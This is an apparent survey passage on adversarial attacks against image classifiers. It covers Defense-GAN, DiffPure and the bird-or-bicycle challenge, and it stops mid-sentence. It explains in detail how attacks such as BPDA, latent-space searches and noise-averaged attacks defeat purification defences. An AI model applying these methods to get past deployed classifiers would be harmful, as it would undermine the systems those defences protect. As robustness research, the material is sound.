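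The usual bounds for photographs are much safer than 0.3 or 0.4 on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19, 38 times the bound of 0.5 in the certified ImageNet results. They also cite work in which L∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is 8/255. Recent comparisons of transfer attacks, however, allow 16/255 on ImageNet. A perturbation of that size can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet class.

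The 21% is for perturbations designed to change the true label, so it can't be taken as the share of invalid successes in AdvGAN's main tests, which used MNIST with a limit of 0.3. An attacker can fool an undefended network without changing the true label. Successes against a robust network are more doubtful, because turning one digit into another may be one of the few remaining ways to change its prediction.

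### Attackers seldom need small changes

Even a bound that always preserves the label may describe an attacker who doesn't exist. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real systems whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could detect, and found no compelling case. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have:

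| What the attacker has to supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | None found |
| A given input with its content intact | A pirated boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems ordinary | A disguise that must get past cameras and guards |
| Any input with the required content or function | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

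Attackers do not always need a subtle perturbation. People who pirate sports broadcasts crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers put up with it because they want to see the match. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which is easier than calculating a perturbation and will work on any classifier. Gilmer and colleagues object to adversarial eyeglasses on similar grounds, because an impostor who has to get past a guard as well as a camera would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that fools both.

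They also argue that norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a viewer, but it is usually a large perturbation under any of the common norms.

This is a strong criticism of defence papers that claim to secure real systems while testing only small perturbations. The bounded test is still useful, though. An attacker who can change pixels freely can also change them slightly, so a classifier that fails the test is vulnerable to that attacker too. Passing the test shows much less, because the attacker isn't limited to small changes.

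The same examples also suggest that attacks don't always need to be realistic. A fake face doesn't have to convince a person if only a phone will check it, and spam can look ridiculous as long as it delivers the advertisement. Knocking over a sign may not involve a classification error, since there may be no sign left for the camera to recognise.

### What realism leaves open

The case for realistic inputs is that they include many things an attacker could present, such as a newly made stop sign. A norm bound around a set of test images excludes nearly all of these, because a photograph of a new object will rarely match a test image pixel by pixel.

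An image can look entirely real and still belong to the wrong class, as Zhao and colleagues' faded 5 may, or to no class at all. People rejected the intended label for more than one in ten of the digits Song and colleagues generated.

Automatic measures of realism such as FID do not take into account the attacker's claimed label, and an auxiliary classifier can make mistakes. People therefore have to check the labels, and they would need to know the subject to make fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds.

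A generative model's probabilities aren't a reliable substitute for human judgement of how realistic an image looks. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) report in *Generative Models for Security* that an image to which a model assigns a high probability may look wrong or even unintelligible to people, while one with a lower probability can look clearer and more realistic. This is partly because details such as the background colour strongly affect the probability.

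Generators also cover only part of the real data, especially when a GAN has collapsed to a few kinds of image. A failed latent search therefore doesn't show that a classifier is safe, because the generator may be unable to produce the images that would fool it. Even a proof that the classifier correctly labels everything from one generator wouldn't cover real images that the generator can't produce. A norm bound at least defines exactly which images a guarantee covers.

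### What a certificate covers

A typical certificate concerns one image, one norm and one radius. It guarantees that

$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

The generated digits of Song and colleagues don't refute it, because they don't have to lie within the radius of any test image.

The classifier could have a valid certificate for a generated 3 that it mislabels. The formula requires the answer to be constant but not necessarily correct, so a proof might show that the classifier labels every image within the radius of this 3 as an 8. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images whose known label matches the prediction.

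The digits that Tramèr and colleagues made are a different challenge because they lie inside the certified radius. The proof still holds, since the prediction stays the same, but the digits contradict the usual interpretation that "87% certified accuracy" means the classifier is sure to get 87% of attacked digits right. That interpretation is correct only if no perturbation within the bound changes the true label.

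### Attacks on and off the data distribution

Real images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids. Researchers often picture them as lying on a curved surface called the data manifold. Moving along the surface might change a letter's slant or thickness, while moving off it produces an image that would never occur in the data. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested where adversarial examples lie relative to this surface.

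They needed a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, so they created FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, resizing and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked classifiers with PGD under an L∞ limit of 0.3. For each attacked image, they then searched for the closest image that the letter-making process could produce.

The closest image was almost always the original letter, so its distance from the attacked image was about the size of the whole perturbation. This means PGD had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they had to estimate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

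In the FONTS experiment, the search for the nearest point on the manifold was given the correct letter and font, and had only to recover how the letter had been transformed. A defender doesn't have that information, so the experiment doesn't show that a defender can undo an attack this way.

Stutz and colleagues also made adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They trained a separate generative model for each class, combining an autoencoder with a GAN, and searched for a small latent change $\zeta$ that raises the classifier's loss:

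$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(G_y(z + \zeta)),\, y\big),$$

where $G_y$ generates images of class $y$, $z$ is the latent vector of the original image, and $\eta$ is 0.3. Their definition also requires $y$ to remain the most probable true label. They relied on the separate models to ensure this, so their attack has the same weakness as other latent searches. They acknowledge that some results, such as a misshapen A, weren't strictly on the true manifold.

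Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images to find out what each attack measures. With more training data, the classifiers made fewer errors on ordinary test images and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are just generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new data of the kind it was trained for. Buzhinsky and colleagues similarly found that accurate classifiers resist latent attacks better, whether or not they are robust to small perturbations.

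The two kinds of attack therefore seem to expose different weaknesses. A successful latent search may mean that the classifier needs more or better training data, whereas a successful PGD attack shows how it behaves on inputs unlike those it would normally receive. The evidence is strongest for FONTS. The link between test errors and on-manifold attacks was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and most of the on-manifold faces from CelebA didn't look realistic. Stutz and colleagues didn't test AdvGAN, so it is unclear whether AdvGAN's discriminator keeps its images any closer to the manifold than PGD's images are.

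### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest that would drop the norm bound and use its rules to deal with label errors. Each classifier had to label pictures as either a bird or a bicycle, but could abstain. To keep it from abstaining on everything, the rules required it to label at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly.

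In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) describe a contest in which attackers would have the classifier's code and parameters and could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. They suggest taking new photographs, rendering 3D models, editing images or using a generative model. One confident mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to go unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

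To exclude ambiguous images, the rules required at least three people to examine each submission and all of them to be certain that it showed either a bird or a bicycle, but not both. The object had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it couldn't be a toy or a drawing. Defenders could appeal against a label, and before awarding the main prize, a review board would check that every rejected image was invalid.

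These rules would make a false claim of success very unlikely, but they exclude many images that classifiers have to handle in practice. Brown and Olsson say they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders. A win would therefore show only that a classifier works on clear pictures of two things that hardly anyone confuses.

The contest was to begin once a defence had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. One attack rotated and shifted images, and the other two made L∞ and L2 perturbations. The project page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the following accuracies, which allow each classifier to abstain on 20% of the images:

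| Classifier | Rotations and shifts | L∞ perturbations | L2 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In April 2020, the organisers were still verifying the perfect score and preparing the full contest. Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the project, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, shows that as of July 2024 the code's last update was in September 2020. The full contest probably never took place, and if so, no defence was tested against unrestricted attackers under these rules.

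The perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of how such a contest would have ended. Brown and colleagues had shown that adding random noise to the input and rounding the classifier's output to 0 or 1 completely stopped both perturbation attacks. This trivial defence blocked the attacks' methods of searching for mistakes but didn't remove the mistakes.

### Does bounded training help against other attacks?

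Results from 2018 to 2020 suggest that training against one kind of bounded perturbation gives little protection against other kinds. In the two-class MNIST version of the warm-up on the contest's project page, a PGD-trained network correctly labelled 19.6% of the digits with L∞ perturbations, while an undefended network labelled none correctly. Both networks scored 0% against rotations and shifts, and against L2 perturbations.

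More varied training data may have helped networks classify rotated and shifted bird-or-bicycle images more than any defence did. The undefended network trained on ImageNet got 92.2% of these images right, compared with 49.5% for one trained on the contest's own extra images. This is what we would expect from the results of Stutz and colleagues, because a slightly rotated photograph of a bird is still a plausible photograph. TRADESv2 and LLR_ADV_TRAIN did well against all three attacks, but their developers knew the attacks in advance.

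Protection may not extend even to larger perturbations of the same kind. Tramèr and colleagues note that an MNIST network trained with PGD at a limit of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. The dSVA generator's high success rate in 2025 against adversarially trained photograph classifiers is some further evidence, because its limit was two and a half times the usual one for ImageNet. However, ordinary errors probably inflated that rate.

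Training against norm-bounded perturbations can also make other weaknesses worse. Tramèr and colleagues cite three studies from 2019 in which networks made robust to norm-bounded noise were less robust to other small perturbations. In their own experiments, a network trained at a limit of 0.2 was worse than an undefended one at detecting when a perturbation of 0.3 or more had changed the digit, even though its robustness faded beyond the training limit.

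## Defense-GAN and the attacks that broke it

Defense-GAN replaces each incoming image with the most similar image a GAN can produce and gives the replacement to the classifier. If the GAN has learned only clean images, the replacement should lack the attacker's perturbation. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) reported that classifiers protected by Defense-GAN kept almost all of their accuracy on MNIST, even when the attacker knew everything about the defence. Later attacks reduced that accuracy to 55%, and then to 3%.

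### Finding the nearest generated image

The defender first trains a Wasserstein GAN on the classifier's own training images, without using labels or attacked images. The generator $G$ can then protect any classifier for that kind of image. When an image $x$ arrives, the defence looks for the latent vector whose generated image is closest to it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2,$$

and the classifier labels $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The set of all images that a generator can produce is its range, and replacing an image with the nearest one in the range is called projection.

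No formula gives $z^*$ directly, so the defence searches for it by gradient descent. It draws $R$ random latent vectors and improves each one for $L$ steps:

$$z_{l+1} = z_l - \eta\, \nabla_z \|G(z_l) - x\|_2^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It then keeps whichever of the $R$ results is closest to $x$. Samangouei and colleagues mostly used 200 steps from each of ten starting points. Because the ten searches run in parallel, this took about two thirds of a second per image on one graphics card.

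Suppose an attacker has covered a 3 with faint static. The generator has only learned to draw clean digits, so its closest match will ideally be a clean 3. The defence relies on two assumptions, that clean images lie close to the generator's range and that perturbations mostly point away from it. The second is only a hypothesis, but the first has some theoretical support, since the average distance from a real image to the range shrinks to zero if the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges.

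The classifier can train on the original images or on their reconstructions. Samangouei and colleagues found little difference between the two on MNIST. The results below are for classifiers trained on reconstructions.

### Why a longer search can restore the perturbation

A better search should find a closer match, but a closer match isn't always a cleaner one. Samangouei and colleagues varied the number of steps on MNIST, using ten starting points and a black-box FGSM attack with an ε of 0.3:

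| Steps ($L$) | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

On clean images, more steps always helped. On attacked images, accuracy peaked at around 400 steps and then fell.

The defence receives only the attacked image $x + \delta$, so it minimises the distance $\|G(z) - (x + \delta)\|_2^2$. At the start, most of that distance comes from the digit's overall shape, which the first few hundred steps get right. Later steps can only reduce the small differences that remain, some of which come from $\delta$. The generator can't produce arbitrary static, but it can thicken a stroke or lighten part of it where this happens to match the perturbation. Stopping early therefore limits how much of the perturbation the reconstruction reproduces.

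The decline was only 2.5 percentage points, and there was no clear peak on Fashion-MNIST. The decline is still awkward for the defender because the best stopping point depends on the attack. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ and $R$ may be hard to tune without knowing the attack in advance.

The number of starting points matters much more. With 100 steps, accuracy on attacked digits rose from 53.3% with one starting point to 94.6% with 20. A single search often gets stuck at a poor match, so accuracy with one starting point was only 70.4% even on clean digits.

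### Reconstruction error as a detector

The distance that remains after the search can also serve as a warning. If clean images lie near the generator's range and attacked ones lie further away, the defender can flag an image as attacked whenever

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 \ge \theta.$$

A low threshold $\theta$ catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. The detector worked best with many search steps and starting points, because a poor search leaves a large error on clean images too. It detected very small perturbations poorly.

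Samangouei and colleagues tested the detector only on FGSM images, which weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knows about the detector can choose an adversarial image from inside the generator's range, where the reconstruction error should be close to zero. Images found by latent search, which contain no perturbation to remove, would probably evade the detector for the same reason if the attacker and defender used similar generators.

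### The original claims

The next table gives the accuracy of model A, the first of four classifiers, on MNIST under white-box attacks. Without an attack, its accuracy was 99.7%. Defense-GAN used 200 steps and ten starting points, and FGSM had an ε of 0.3. MagNet is an earlier defence that cleans images in a single pass.

| Attack | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
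| FGSM | 21.7% | 98.8% | 19.1% | 65.1% |
| FGSM from a random start | 17.9% | 98.8% | 17.1% | 77.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 14.1% | 98.9% | 3.8% | 7.7% |

The adversarial training here used only FGSM images, so it is a weaker rival than the PGD version of Mądry and colleagues.

Defense-GAN worked less well on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. In the black-box test, the attacker used FGSM against a substitute trained on the target's outputs. As ε rose from 0.10 to 0.30, the accuracy of a classifier with Defense-GAN fell from 88.4% to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST, even with 400 steps, but only from 98.6% to 93.1% on MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the perturbation, and point out that even people find it difficult to classify clothing images at an ε of 0.30. If so, some of these errors may be due to unclear images rather than a weakness in the classifier.

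The black-box and white-box results are inconsistent, though. On Fashion-MNIST with an ε of 0.3, model A kept 87.9% accuracy under white-box FGSM, but only 58.6% or 47.9% under black-box FGSM, depending on the substitute model. All four classifiers did worse under the black-box attack on both datasets. A white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack, so by the paper's own figures model A's white-box accuracy was at most about 48%, and the white-box attacks tested had not made effective use of the extra information available to them.

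### A defence that hides its gradients

FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack both need gradients. With Defense-GAN in place, a change to $x$ alters every step of the search, and each step affects all the later ones. To compute the gradient exactly, the attacker has to unroll the search, treating its 200 steps as layers of a deep network, and apply the chain rule through all of them.

This uses a lot of memory and can produce numbers too large or too small to be useful. Over 200 steps, the effect of a small change grows about 190 million times if each step multiplies it by 1.1, and shrinks to less than a billionth of its size if each step multiplies it by 0.9. Samangouei and colleagues presented this difficulty as an advantage and devoted an appendix to it.

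They also argued that a longer search makes the defence stronger against such attacks, because model A's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. But a 25-step search gives poor reconstructions, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with gradients. Accuracy also rose over the same range on clean images and under the black-box attack, where the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the search.

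Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this problem was. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design leaves attackers without a useful gradient, and described three causes. A defence may include an operation that has no gradient, such as rounding. It may behave randomly, so a gradient from one run misleads the attacker on the next. Or, like Defense-GAN, it may run a long computation in which gradients vanish or explode.

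Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

One of their warning signs is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, as happened here. Another is an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation. A working attack should then succeed every time, because it could replace a 3 with an 8. Samangouei and colleagues had set no limit for the Carlini-Wagner attack, yet it fooled the most vulnerable classifier only about 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%.

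### Approximating the missing gradient

Athalye and colleagues got round the missing gradient with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the part that can't be differentiated with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient.

The simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Defense-GAN is supposed to return an image close to the one it received. If it does, then brightening one pixel of the input slightly should brighten the same pixel of the output by about the same amount. Writing $g$ for the whole projection step and $f$ for the classifier,

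$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

To take one step of the attack, the attacker:

1. runs Defense-GAN on the current attacked image to get $G(z^*)$,
2. computes the classifier's gradient at $G(z^*)$, which takes a single backward pass,
3. changes the attacked image in the direction of that gradient.

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. The forward pass has to use the real defence, because the classifier's weaknesses at $x$ may differ from its weaknesses at $G(z^*)$. On PixelDefend, a similar defence with a different kind of generative model, this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

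The attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%, using perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 4. (The paper gives this as 0.0051 because it divides the norm by the 784 pixels.) This disproved the original claim but left open whether the remaining 55% was real robustness.

### Why a perfect projection wouldn't help

Athalye and colleagues then asked what would happen if Defense-GAN always found the nearest image in the generator's range. The attacker could look for an adversarial example that is already in the range, by choosing a latent vector to minimise

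$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)).$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original $x$, and $\ell$ is low when the classifier mislabels the generated image. The attack starts its search from the latent vector that best reconstructs $x$. The gradient of this objective is easy to compute because it passes through the generator only once and never through Defense-GAN's search.

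The search always succeeded, taking under a minute per image. A perfect projection would leave the images it found unchanged, because they are already in the generator's range, so the classifier would still mislabel them. Athalye and colleagues conclude that the principle behind Defense-GAN gives 0% accuracy.

The attack needed perturbations with an average L2 norm of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier, because the attacker can use only changes that the generator can produce. A perfect projection would therefore force the attacker to use perturbations nearly 50% larger, but it wouldn't prevent the attack.

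The real Defense-GAN resisted these images because its search is imperfect. The search starts from random latent vectors and stops early, so it usually ends at a slightly different image instead of reproducing the input exactly, and the classifier may label that image correctly.

### The overpowered attack

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) completed the break of Defense-GAN in *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They began with a general version of the defence, which projects an image onto a generator's range, rejects the image if it is more than $\eta$ from its projection, and otherwise classifies the projection.

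Suppose an attacker changes $x$ into $x'$, at most ε away, and both pass the distance check. Their projections $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ are each within $\eta$ of the image they replace. By the triangle inequality, the two projections can't be more than $2\eta + \epsilon$ apart. Every successful attack must therefore correspond to a solution of

$$\max_{z, z'} L\big(f(G(z)), f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + \epsilon,$$

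where $L$ measures how much the classifier's two outputs differ. The attack searches for a pair of latent vectors that produce similar images with very different classifications.

Jalal and colleagues call this attack overpowered because the attacker can choose both images and control where the projection ends up. If no pair within the limit gets different labels, no attack within ε can change the output of the defence, however badly its search performs. Finding a pair with different labels doesn't prove that such an attack exists, because the pair may correspond to no real image.

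The limit can also be loose. If $\eta$ is 2 and ε is 1.5, the two images can be up to 5.5 apart, which on MNIST could be enough to make them different digits. In a test with a male-or-female classifier for CelebA faces, 93% of the pairs were within the distance limit, and the classifier gave different labels to the two images in 57% of those. Some pairs had small but meaningful differences, such as facial hair, and none of them fooled the complete defence.

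To attack Defense-GAN on real test images, Jalal and colleagues fixed one image of the pair. Given a digit $x$ with the correct label $y$, they searched for

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[ L\Big(f\Big(G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big),\, y\Big)\Big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051,$$

where $L$ here rewards a wrong label and $\tau$ is random noise, which the formula rescales to a length of $\sigma$. Without the noise, this is almost the same search that Athalye and colleagues had used against a perfect projection, and which had failed against the real one. The noise makes up the difference. At each step, the attack averages over 100 noisy copies of the generated image, so it looks for a place where the classifier is wrong about the whole neighbourhood. Defense-GAN may then miss the exact image and still end up at one that the classifier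 mislabels.

This reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images to 3%. BPDA had left accuracy at 55% with a perturbation limit at least as large.

Athalye and colleagues had run Defense-GAN with 20,000 steps per search instead of 200, which might have weakened it because long searches can restore the perturbation. Jalal and colleagues therefore repeated their attack with the original 200 steps and ten starting points, and accuracy fell to 5%. This setting was slightly harder to attack because the results of short searches vary more, so they tried six values of $\sigma$ from 1 to 3.5 for each image.

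The perturbation limit, an L2 norm of 4, is generous. It is enough to turn 16 black pixels white, not far below the about 25 pixels that Tramèr and colleagues changed to alter what people saw in a digit. Jalal and colleagues didn't ask people to label their images, so a few of the successful attacks may have turned one digit into another. The defence would still have failed unless this were true of nearly all of them. Jalal and colleagues also used the overpowered attack to train more robust classifiers.

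### MagNet and APE-GAN

Other defences clean an image in one pass through a network, with no search. MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder has learned to rebuild clean images, so it should pull an attacked image back towards them. The defender can also train several autoencoders and pick one at random for each image. APE-GAN, which Shen and colleagues proposed the same year, trains a GAN to remove perturbations.

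A single pass is much faster than Defense-GAN's 2,000 gradient steps, but the attacker can differentiate through it as easily as through the classifier. Together, the cleaner and the classifier form one slightly deeper network, which standard attacks can break. Jalal and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner had successfully attacked both defences.

MagNet's designers had assumed that the attacker wouldn't know the autoencoder's parameters. When Samangouei and colleagues gave the attacker full access, model A's accuracy under FGSM was 19.1% with MagNet and 21.7% with no defence. Under one of their black-box attacks, MagNet raised accuracy from 63.4% to 69.4%, while Defense-GAN raised it to 93.1%. Defense-GAN was the better filter against an attacker who didn't know about it, but this is a modest advantage.

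### Purifying with a diffusion model

Diffusion models have replaced GANs in most work on purification, as they have in most attacks that generate whole images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known method, DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the attacked image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\; n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

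The diffusion model then removes the noise gradually, and the classifier labels the result. The time $t^*$, between 0 and 1, sets $\alpha$ and hence the amount of noise. The noise is meant to swamp the perturbation so that the diffusion model restores the picture without it.

The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying the image's content. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1. The noise at that point is several times larger than the perturbation but still leaves the object recognisable.

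They support the method with two theorems. The first proves that as noise increases, the distribution of attacked images never moves further from the distribution of clean ones. This is true but weak, because the same proof applies to any two distributions, such as images of cats and images of dogs. The theorem doesn't show that noise erases the perturbation before it erases the features that identify the class.

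The second theorem limits the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1}\; C_\delta + \gamma C_s,$$

where $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are positive constants. The right-hand side is smallest when $t^* = 0$, which means no purification at all, and even then it equals the size of the perturbation. The bound is a good reason not to add too much noise, but it doesn't show that purification brings an image any closer to the original.

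The evidence for DiffPure is therefore experimental. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, it kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. On ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure scored 40.9%, three points more than the best adversarially trained one. DiffPure also resisted attacks it wasn't tuned for. It scored 55.0% against an attack that slightly warps the image, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on L∞ perturbations.

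Nie and colleagues also compared DiffPure with purifiers based on StyleGAN2. The task was to detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities, with an L∞ limit of 16/255, under BPDA averaged over repeated runs:

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GAN, search for a latent vector | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GAN, encoder followed by a search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN, encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |
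| DiffPure | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The first of these is closest to Defense-GAN, and it did worst. A thorough search reproduces the photograph most faithfully, which helps on clean images, but it seems to reproduce the perturbation too. Samangouei and colleagues had noticed a much milder form of this problem on MNIST. The encoder's 75.0% is less convincing, because an attacker could differentiate through the encoder instead of approximating it.

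According to Nie and colleagues, DiffPure is also too slow for real-time use and can't defend against changes in colour.

### Re-evaluating DiffPure

Like Defense-GAN, DiffPure runs a long loop that is hard to differentiate. Storing every denoising step for a backward pass takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs very little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

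Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced it with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the chain is short enough to fit in memory. The attacker computes gradients through this short chain and uses them to attack the long one. Because DiffPure adds different noise each time, Lee and Kim also averaged each gradient over 20 runs. The table shows how much DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack, with the same perturbation limit of 8/255 throughout.

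| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity approximation | 81.5% |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method (Nie and colleagues) | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.6% |
| PGD | Surrogate process | 46.8% |

Under the strongest of these attacks, DiffPure is much less robust than the adversarially trained network it had seemed to beat. AutoAttack turned out to be weaker than PGD against a randomised defence. The robust accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, dropped from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%.

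BPDA did worst here, although it had worked on PixelDefend and partly on Defense-GAN. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why. Blurring an image or compressing it as a JPEG returns something close to the input, so the identity function approximates these operations well. That approximation is inaccurate for a diffusion purifier, which makes large, structured changes even to clean images. A purifier that has survived only BPDA may therefore be no more secure than DiffPure was.

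*DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps as well as at the classifier's output, which gives the attacker a usable signal along the whole chain. On CIFAR-10, it reports robust accuracy over 20% lower than earlier attacks had found, and on ImageNet over 10% lower. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even the improved tests of DiffPure were insufficient, partly because the surrogate process doesn't give the full gradient, and that attacks on random defences need enough steps and samples.

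### Randomness or cleaning?

Some of Nie and colleagues' own results suggest that DiffPure doesn't work mainly by removing perturbations. When they replaced its random denoising with a deterministic version, accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. It is hard to see why randomness would matter so much if the denoiser were simply removing perturbations.

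*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this more directly by giving the attacker the random numbers the purifier would use. The study concluded that diffusion purifiers can't remove adversarial perturbations, and resist attacks mostly because the attacker can't predict which way the randomness will push the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reached a similar conclusion by measuring how purifiers respond to small changes. It found that purification rarely restores the original image, and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent direction.

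Randomness can still be a legitimate defence, as in randomised smoothing, which depends on it and comes with a proof of robustness. But an attacker who averages over enough runs can find perturbations that work for most random draws, as Jalal and colleagues did against Defense-GAN. The protection randomness gives then depends partly on how much computation the attacker can use.

### Diffusion purifiers in 2025 and 2026

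By 2025, researchers no longer accepted DiffPure's first results without question. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports both the original 70.64% and a later estimate of 45.83%, which is close to what Lee and Kim had found. The later estimate is still much higher than Defense-GAN's 3% and was measured on photographs instead of digits, although the two attacks used different norms.

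Testing still takes a lot of computation, which affects what researchers report. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attempt to attack a diffusion purifier by training a second network to imitate it and using that network's gradients. The attack did no better than random noise. Ordinary PGD then reduced the estimated worst-case accuracy of a weaker purifier, with only nine diffusion steps, to 14.1%, but this took two days on two high-end processors. The attack may not have caused all of the errors, since a purifier's randomness can make the classifier mislabel an image it usually gets right.

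Researchers often test new purifiers with attacks that need less computation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which adjusts the amount of noise to each image, uses Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients in all its experiments because exact gradients take too much computation. It acknowledges that the two differ slightly. The compromise is sensible, but *ADBM* had already criticised the surrogate, so the results are probably best read as upper limits on robustness.

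The most damaging recent result comes from DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues that doesn't keep to the usual norm bounds. It makes gradual changes across large areas of an image and uses learned measures of similarity, such as LPIPS, to keep them unobtrusive. These changes look more like natural variation in lighting or shading than noise, so a denoiser tends not to remove them. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%.

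This doesn't contradict the 46.8%, which applies only to changes of up to 8/255, but it weakens one of the main attractions of purification, which was that it needs no assumptions about the attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that individual defences tend to work against particular kinds of attack and that none covers them all.

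*TARO* also proposes a new diffusion purifier and reports that it is substantially more robust to DiffBreak than DiffPure is. This evidence comes from the purifier's designers, as it did for Defense-GAN and DiffPure, and both of those defences did far worse once other researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

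## Training classifiers on generated attacks

Xiao and colleagues suggested that AdvGAN's speed might "potentially accelerate adversarial training". Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into making the attacks. With seven-step PGD, each batch needs seven backward passes through the classifier to find the perturbations and one more to update the classifier. A trained generator would supply the perturbations in a single forward pass.

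### A game with three networks

The generator has to train alongside the changing classifier. With AdvGAN's losses, each round starts with a discriminator step. The generator then takes a step to lower $L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$ against the current classifier $f$, and the classifier takes a step to lower

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + G(x)), y)\big].$$

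This takes about two backward passes through the classifier instead of eight, plus the work on the other two networks.

The saving comes at a cost, because a generator can't tailor its attack to each image as closely as PGD can. If both stay within the same norm bound, then

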